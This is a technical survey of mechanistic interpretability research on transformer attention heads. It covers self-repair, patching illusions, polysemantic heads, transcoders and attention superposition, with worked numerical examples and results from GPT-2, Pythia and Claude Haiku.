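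Does a backup really switch on? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that it was active all along. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit and a later component subtracts half of the total. The logit is 2. Without the first head it is 1, so a head that contributed 2 seems to be worth only 1, although the later component follows the same rule in both cases. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by setting an important upstream component to different doses λ and fitting the contribution of each downstream direction r to a straight line,

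E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the direction works against the upstream signal. The directions were chosen for their readable token lists, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the indirect object task followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Slopes were also larger in magnitude when the upstream component's write direction more closely matched the direction the downstream one reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This match can be computed from the weights, so a researcher could list likely compensators before ablating anything.

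They take this as the single explanation of self-repair, which seems too strong. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contribute more as the removals go on, and copy suppression falls almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts. But when the experiment only stops selected later heads from reading the retrieval heads' direct output, the copy-suppression heads still respond and the backup heads do not. The backup heads seem to depend on a longer route through the network.

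### Patching that switches on an unused pathway

Activation patching replaces part of one run's activations with those of another run. Researchers often patch a single direction and, if the answer changes, conclude that the direction carries the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show how this conclusion can be wrong.

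The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it if it were not always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

For x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the values for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, even though the direction leaves out the third value, the only one that normally affects the output.

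Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to the layer 8 MLP, which is between the inhibition heads and the name movers, and to the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant.

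| What they patched | Fall in the margin for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction computed from the name movers' attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

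A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space cannot affect the output. Most of the trained direction's effect came from combining one of these dimensions with one that is normally inactive.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the third test in the table would also reject correct directions. In the three-value network, the working direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that cannot reach the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the second part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the working direction would fail the test. They also consider 4.2 per cent of answers flipped too few to count as a finding. The first objection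 is correct, but the comparison with the whole MLP still holds. Replacing the whole MLP slightly helps the model, so the MLP is unlikely to contain the information that decides the answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) generalises that comparison by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If one direction in the MLP moves the margin by 46.7 per cent and the whole MLP moves it by −8, the rest of the MLP must move it by about −55. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without representing the concept any better, and training that rewards larger effects will favour such parts. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire final state did. Across fourteen models, instead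 training the direction to match the size of the whole state's effect removed most of the excess.

Merullo and colleagues used SVD to find inhibition directions in the weights. Swapping activations along these directions had less effect than patching a trained direction in the residual stream. But patching the trained direction also had more effect than patching the whole residual stream, so part of its lead probably comes from the training. SVD does not optimize for this effect, so the directions from the weights look better than they do from the first comparison alone.

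Attention heads can have the same problem. Every direction in the 64 numbers that a GPT-2 small head passes to W_O affects the head's output, because W_O has rank 64. But some query directions may have no effect. If the keys in a text occupy only a few directions, changing a query along a direction orthogonal to all of them does not change the attention on that text, and a trained query direction could get its variation from such a direction.

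### A copying score and two wrong explanations

Ordinary controls can change an interpretation, as an experiment on a much smaller model shows. A researcher trained a character-level transformer with six layers of four heads on texts by Nietzsche and computed every head's copying score. The first head in the last layer scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. A 64-by-64 matrix of independent random numbers usually scores within 0.05 of zero, so the head with the second-highest score was also worth examining.

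After adjusting for the lengths of the embeddings, the top head's strongest effect on a character's own logit was for the quotation mark, at 0.594. This suggested that the head keeps track of quotations, in which case it should attend to a quotation mark that is still open. But it was an induction head. On a few test sentences, it mostly attended to whatever character had followed an earlier copy of the current one, whether or not quotation marks were involved. Swapping "cat" for "dog" in a sentence moved its attention to the corresponding character of the new word.

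The OV matrix also suggested that the head closes brackets, since attending to "(" raised the logit of ")" by 0.556 and attending to ")" lowered the logit of "(". But a head that closes brackets would also need to attend to the bracket that is still open, and in "A (B (C) D" this head attended more to the second opening bracket, which is already closed, than to the first. It generally attended to the latest opening bracket, closed or not.

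Both wrong explanations came from the OV matrix, and the attention pattern refuted them. The evidence for the final description is modest. The researcher used a handful of handwritten prompts, one repeated sequence did not produce the induction pattern, and nobody removed the head to see what the model would lose.

### An order of work

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The order of the work also matters, because a prediction written down after the experiment is hard to refute.

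1. State the hypothesis, including where the head attends, what it writes, and on which inputs. For example: "In any text with nested brackets, the head attends to the latest bracket that is still open and raises the logit of its partner."
2. Compute the spectral measure and its random baseline, using matrices of the same shape and, ideally, the same singular values with random directions. List every head that clears the baseline.
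3. Predict the head's behaviour on inputs that played no part in forming the hypothesis, such as deeper nesting, other kinds of bracket, and brackets that are already closed. Then run the model on them.
4. Intervene in both directions. Keep only the directions that the hypothesis names, then remove only those, and compare each result with random directions and with random heads from the same layer. Use log-probabilities, try more than one kind of ablation, and repeat the removal with likely backups gone. If a trained direction is involved, patch the whole state as well.
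5. Report what would have refuted the claim, with the thresholds chosen beforehand, and what happened. Here, more attention to a closed bracket than to an open one would refute it, and so would a loss after ablation no larger than that from random heads in the same layer, unless removing the backups too makes the difference appear.

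## Heads that perform several operations or one high-rank operation

Describing a head as "attending to the latest open bracket" assumes that it does one thing. Interventions on bracketed text can confirm this hypothesis without revealing what the head does on other text. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B passed every test on days and months, but it also completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating such a head disturbs all its operations at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not what it does.

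The spectrum doesn't count the operations either, because the rank of a matrix doesn't measure the complexity of what it does.

### Four heads, two ranks

A skip-trigram is a rule that predicts a token from an earlier token and the current one, for example "mind" after "keep … in". A head that implements only this rule needs one read direction and one write direction. We can compare this head with three heads that each handle 64 words, represented by perpendicular unit vectors.

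| Head | What it does | Singular values of W_OV | What a full description needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-trigram | Reads "keep" and promotes "mind" | one 1 | one pair of words |
| Copier | Promotes whichever word it reads | 64 ones | "copy" |
| Three jobs | Copies 30 words, maps 12 months to the next month, maps 22 countries to their capitals | 64 ones | three short rules |
| Lookup table | Maps each word to another of the 64 in a shuffled order | 64 ones | a list of 64 pairs |

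The last three heads have the same flat spectrum, so no formula for effective rank can distinguish them. One word is enough to describe the copier, but specifying a particular shuffle of 64 words takes about 296 bits, because there are about 10^89 possible shuffles.

Unequal singular values wouldn't help tell these heads apart. If the head with three jobs handled capitals twice as strongly as its other two jobs, it would have 22 singular values of 2 and 42 of 1, but so would a copier that copies 22 of its words twice as strongly as the others. Copying scores, which are based on eigenvalues, do better. They are 1 for the copier, 30/42 or about 0.71 for the head with three jobs (if the capitals' directions are perpendicular to everything the head reads), and about 0 for the lookup table. But a copier with some noise in its weights could also score 0.71.

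Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the copying rule in terms of features. For any feature X that a copying head reads, the head writes say(X), the feature that makes the model produce X. A previous-token head similarly turns X into prev(X), "the previous token was X". Adding more features raises the operation's rank but does not make the rule longer.

The length of a description also depends on what the reader knows. "Country to capital" is a short description only for people who already know the capitals, and anyone else would need a list of all 22 pairs. So a head that looks like a lookup table may follow a rule that nobody has named yet.

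### When should one head count as several?

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported an attempt to build the answer into a training objective. They trained a wide layer of many simple heads to imitate an attention layer of a language model, and they wanted it to put unrelated rules into separate heads without breaking up induction. Their penalty for each head was

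(‖W_QK‖_* × ‖W_OV‖_*)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1,

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

Suppose two unrelated skip-trigrams each need one singular value of 1 in each matrix. If a single head implements both, each matrix has nuclear norm 2, so the penalty is (2 × 2)^β = 4^β. With one skip-trigram in each of two heads, the total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Two heads therefore have a lower penalty whenever β is above 1/2.

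With β = 3/4, an induction head with 64 singular values of 1 in each matrix has a penalty of (64 × 64)^(3/4) = 512. If we split it into 64 heads that each write one direction, each head still needs the whole QK matrix to find its matches, so the total penalty is 64 × 64^(3/4), or about 1,448. The single head has a lower penalty whenever β is below 1.

The penalty therefore depends on how the head uses the QK and OV matrices together, which neither spectrum shows. An induction head can copy any content for any match, so every combination of QK direction and OV direction is useful. In a head with two unrelated rules, each match goes with only one content.

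The trained layer contained heads that implemented specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction. But the results were messy, probably because the training was badly tuned, and Jermyn and colleagues moved on to simpler experiments. They compare the whole update to preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Counting operations in GPT-2 small

Most evidence that heads do several things comes from sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the averaged values of all 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, just before W_O, and joined them into one vector of 768 numbers. Each direction d in the autoencoder's dictionary consists of 12 slices of 64 numbers, one per head, so the share of head k in a feature is

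‖d_k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_j‖.

For each of the model's 144 heads, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest share for that head. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform at least two different tasks.

The figure is a rough estimate because ten features are a small sample of what a head writes, and a person has to judge whether they are related. A copying head's list might contain features for ten different words, which the person would have to recognise as one rule. The shares also depend on the scale of each head's values, which is arbitrary. Multiplying each slice by that head's W_O before measuring it would remove this dependence.

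They checked one case without the autoencoder. The features for head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it does two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text ("Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicting the random-looking code at the end of a Twitter image link. They built synthetic prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. On both tasks, removing head 2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

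Features can also distinguish two heads that share a label. Heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 are both induction heads. On random repeated text, head 5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction predicts even when only one preceding token matched. Head 1 put less than 0.3 there when one token matched and more than 0.7 when two or more did. On real text with two matching tokens, Kissane and colleagues replaced the earlier one with a random token. Head 1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

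### A head with three jobs and a missing decade

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied heads in the company's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text, instead of on prompts written for one task. One of the heads they studied, in an early layer, was already known to help the model track line width. It attends from each line break to the previous one, and earlier heads provide the character counts.

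On ordinary text, the same head does two other things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret".

Three patterns of tokens could still be one operation if the head receives similar vectors in all three cases. Luger and colleagues therefore collected the query, key and output for the pairs of positions where the head writes the most, and plotted each set on its principal components. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, although the researchers had labelled the pairs by behaviour using only the tokens.

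They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not as a test, and the plots can mislead in two ways. Clusters can appear when there is only one operation. For example, the keys of a correct letter head in Chinchilla form four clusters, one for each answer letter, but looking up the right letter is one operation. Two operations can also appear as a single cloud. Suppose that two operations sit at +1 and −1 along one direction, with a spread of 0.1 around each, and that ten other directions each have variance 4. The operations are 20 standard deviations apart, but the direction separating them has a variance of only 1.01, so it ranks eleventh among the principal components.

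For the line-width head, the token patterns agree with the clusters, and nearly all the examples the researchers browsed fit one of the three behaviours, so the case for polysemanticity is fairly strong. They propose a more direct test but did not carry it out. It would involve finding weights for three separate heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output.

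The attention patterns and the features behind them both suggested that the head joins the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They give no explanation for the cut-off, which is easy to miss because the simple rule is right for 987 of the 1,000 years. A random sample of ten years would include none after 1986 about 88 per cent of the time.

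### A head whose activations form one cloud

The correct letter heads in Chinchilla have a counterpart in Haiku. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had traced how the model answers a multiple-choice question. They wrote the residual vectors at the two positions as sums of sparse autoencoder features, plus a constant and an error. The attention score is then mostly a sum of terms

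a_f b_g (f^T W_QK g),

one for each pair of a query feature f with strength a_f and a key feature g with strength b_g. The largest terms paired a "correct answer" feature on the right option with features at the end of the prompt for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Moving the "correct answer" feature to a wrong option shifted the model's answer.

Kamath and colleagues warn that they name heads after the prompt they are studying, and that a head probably has other roles elsewhere. HeadVis confirmed this for the answer-selection head. None of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

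Luger and colleagues then computed the feature pairs on other examples, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. The OV side always copied what was stored at the attended token. On the QK side, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The sets of features in the examples did not overlap.

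To investigate whether the head has one behaviour or many that share a template, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix, W_K, and looked for the features that W_K maps closest to it. These were other features that mark content as relevant, although they are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the nearest features were about years.

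They think the answer-selection head probably does one thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "attends to relevant content" is too vague for any example to contradict. With a precise description, they could check every example against it. The head may be the fourth kind in the table above, a high-rank rule with no short description, or the second kind, with a description that nobody has found. The spectrum can't distinguish these two cases, and so far the features haven't either.

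### A head that avoids members of the same set

The last of the Haiku heads is even harder to interpret. Its top query and key tokens are mostly places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi never did.

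To test the pattern, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in the same country, when one of them is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Ranking the five cities at random would give 20 per cent.

The geometry of the QK circuit is consistent with this. With the average query subtracted from each country's query and the average key from each city's key, the head's query for a country had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign. The −0.47 is the main finding, since the near-zero figure is partly a result of subtracting the average query, which forces the positive and negative values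 for each city to balance across countries.

A country attends mostly to the foreign city because its own cities have negative scores, not because the foreign city has a positive one. If a country's own four cities each score −3 and the foreign one scores 0, softmax gives the foreign city 83 per cent of the attention the five receive.

On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved only places from one region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a". This happened because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08.

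Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. That is higher than for Zambia, as the hypothesis predicts, but far below 0.87, so something particular to Ivory Coast or to the original wording must also contribute. Luger and colleagues consider same-set suppression part of what this head does with places. No table of tokens would have revealed this suppression in the Zambian text, because the relevant feature was stored at a word unrelated to Zambia.

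### A continuum of sizes

We can't tell how common each type is from four hand-picked heads. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a general answer with multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with a large set of learned features. Each feature works in three steps.

1. An encoder reads the residual vector x_j at each position j and gives the feature a strength a(x_j), which is usually zero.
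2. The feature moves that strength to later positions. It has no attention pattern of its own and uses a weighted combination of the patterns of the original heads, Σ_h w_h A^h_ij. The weights w_h can be negative.
3. At the destination, a decoder writes the feature's single output direction, scaled by the strength that arrived.

Training makes the sum of the features match the layer's output while keeping few features active. Because the attention patterns come from the original model, the method can show what information moves and between which positions, but not why the heads attend where they do.

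Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature writes in only one direction, so an operation that needs many directions, such as induction, appears as a cluster of features with nearly the same weights w_h. Skip-trigrams should appear as tiny clusters. If heads came in two types, the cluster sizes should fall into two groups.

Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law for a wide range of cluster counts, with many small clusters, fewer medium ones and very few large ones. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together gave a similar result. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that attention behaviours form a continuum, in which some induction features may move large parts of the residual stream and others only small parts.

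This is evidence against two sharply separate types, but cluster size is an indirect measure of rank. A copying operation of rank 64 could appear as 64 features or as thousands, one for each word it copies, so cluster size depends on both the operation's rank and how finely the transcoder divides it.

### One operation spread over several heads

A single head can perform many operations, and a single operation can be spread over several heads. Researchers call the second case attention superposition, by analogy with the way MLP neurons share features.

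The two situations can occur separately. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing heads with neurons. A neuron writes along one direction, so if it responds to both Korean text and academic citations, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two. A head can write along 64 or more directions, depending on its head dimension. It can write its output for calendar years in one subspace and its output for split words in another, so later layers can distinguish them without other heads.

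To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second set of transcoders in which each feature had to use the attention pattern of a single head. At the same reconstruction error, these usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features, and their features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for superposition. Part of the gap could arise because a weighted combination of patterns gives every feature more freedom to fit the data, whether or not the model combines heads this way.

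The sharing may also extend across layers. The autoencoder trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders did to reach the same error.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more concrete example from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. In the layer with the model's clearest previous-token head, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had it.

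The clearest previous-token head gives only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and brackets, which makes heads attend back to the last syntactic boundary, at distances that vary by head. So the head performs more than one operation and shares each of them with other heads.

Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that nobody has confirmed attention superposition in a real language model. As evidence, they would want a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token case doesn't meet this standard, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in each head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also doesn't call this case superposition, reserving the term for layers that carry out more computations than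 they have heads.

### Rank-one pieces split a single rule

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that compute their own attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these replace the 12 original heads of a layer, and only the 64 most active contribute at any token. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, so its OV matrix has rank 1. Its QK matrix has the full head dimension of 64, but groups of 64 small heads share one to save parameters. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs built with this method for the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

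To see where the small heads come from, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of each one's output. One original head was enough for about half of them, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (The main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25 per cent, which doesn't agree with the half reported in the appendix.)

Many of the small heads are easy to interpret. On "36+62=" in Llama-3.1 8B, three of them fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three pick out 62 in the same way.

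Methods that allow only one output direction per part split up operations that have a short description. He and colleagues found separate small heads that perform induction for the word "you", for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of autoencoder features of the form "this particular word comes next by induction". Luger and colleagues point out that autoencoders on attention output, multi-token transcoders and the small heads all share this weakness. They split copying and succession into many parts that might be better understood as one behaviour.

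An objective that rewards few active pieces encourages splitting a head into many pieces. Suppose a head copies a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream. Sixty-four rank-one pieces would reproduce this operation exactly, but a typical token has some component along all 64 directions, so all 64 pieces would be active. A dictionary with one piece for each token in the vocabulary needs about 50,000 pieces, but only one has to be active at a time. The objective therefore favors the dictionary, even though the head only copies. Counting the pieces exaggerates the complexity of a copying head for the same reason that a flat spectrum does.

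*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reduces one form of splitting, in which a method invents a separate narrow piece for every context. It counts pieces as unused only if they can be removed in any combination, including the most damaging one, without changing the output. If the method split an operation by context, leaving some of the supposedly unused pieces in place would distort the output. When the number of available pieces grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features whenever more were available. But each piece still has rank 1, so a copying operation would need at least as many value pieces as it has dimensions.

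The QK side is hard to split into separate operations at all. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" after seeing "Aunt Mary Sue" earlier. Two kinds of feature pair independently raise the attention score. "Mary" matches "the token after Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" matches itself. The crossed pairs contribute little. If we score the matching pairs 1 and the crossed pairs 0, the table of interactions is a 2-by-2 identity matrix, which has rank 2. In a rank-one table with 1s on the diagonal, the crossed scores would have to multiply to 1, so neither could be 0.

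He et al. found that performance dropped sharply when the QK dimension of their small heads fell below the original 64. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one QK features but could not match them closely using far fewer active features than the head dimension. The reconstruction relied almost entirely on about 1,000 induction features, no matter how many others were available. They then turned to QK features of higher rank.
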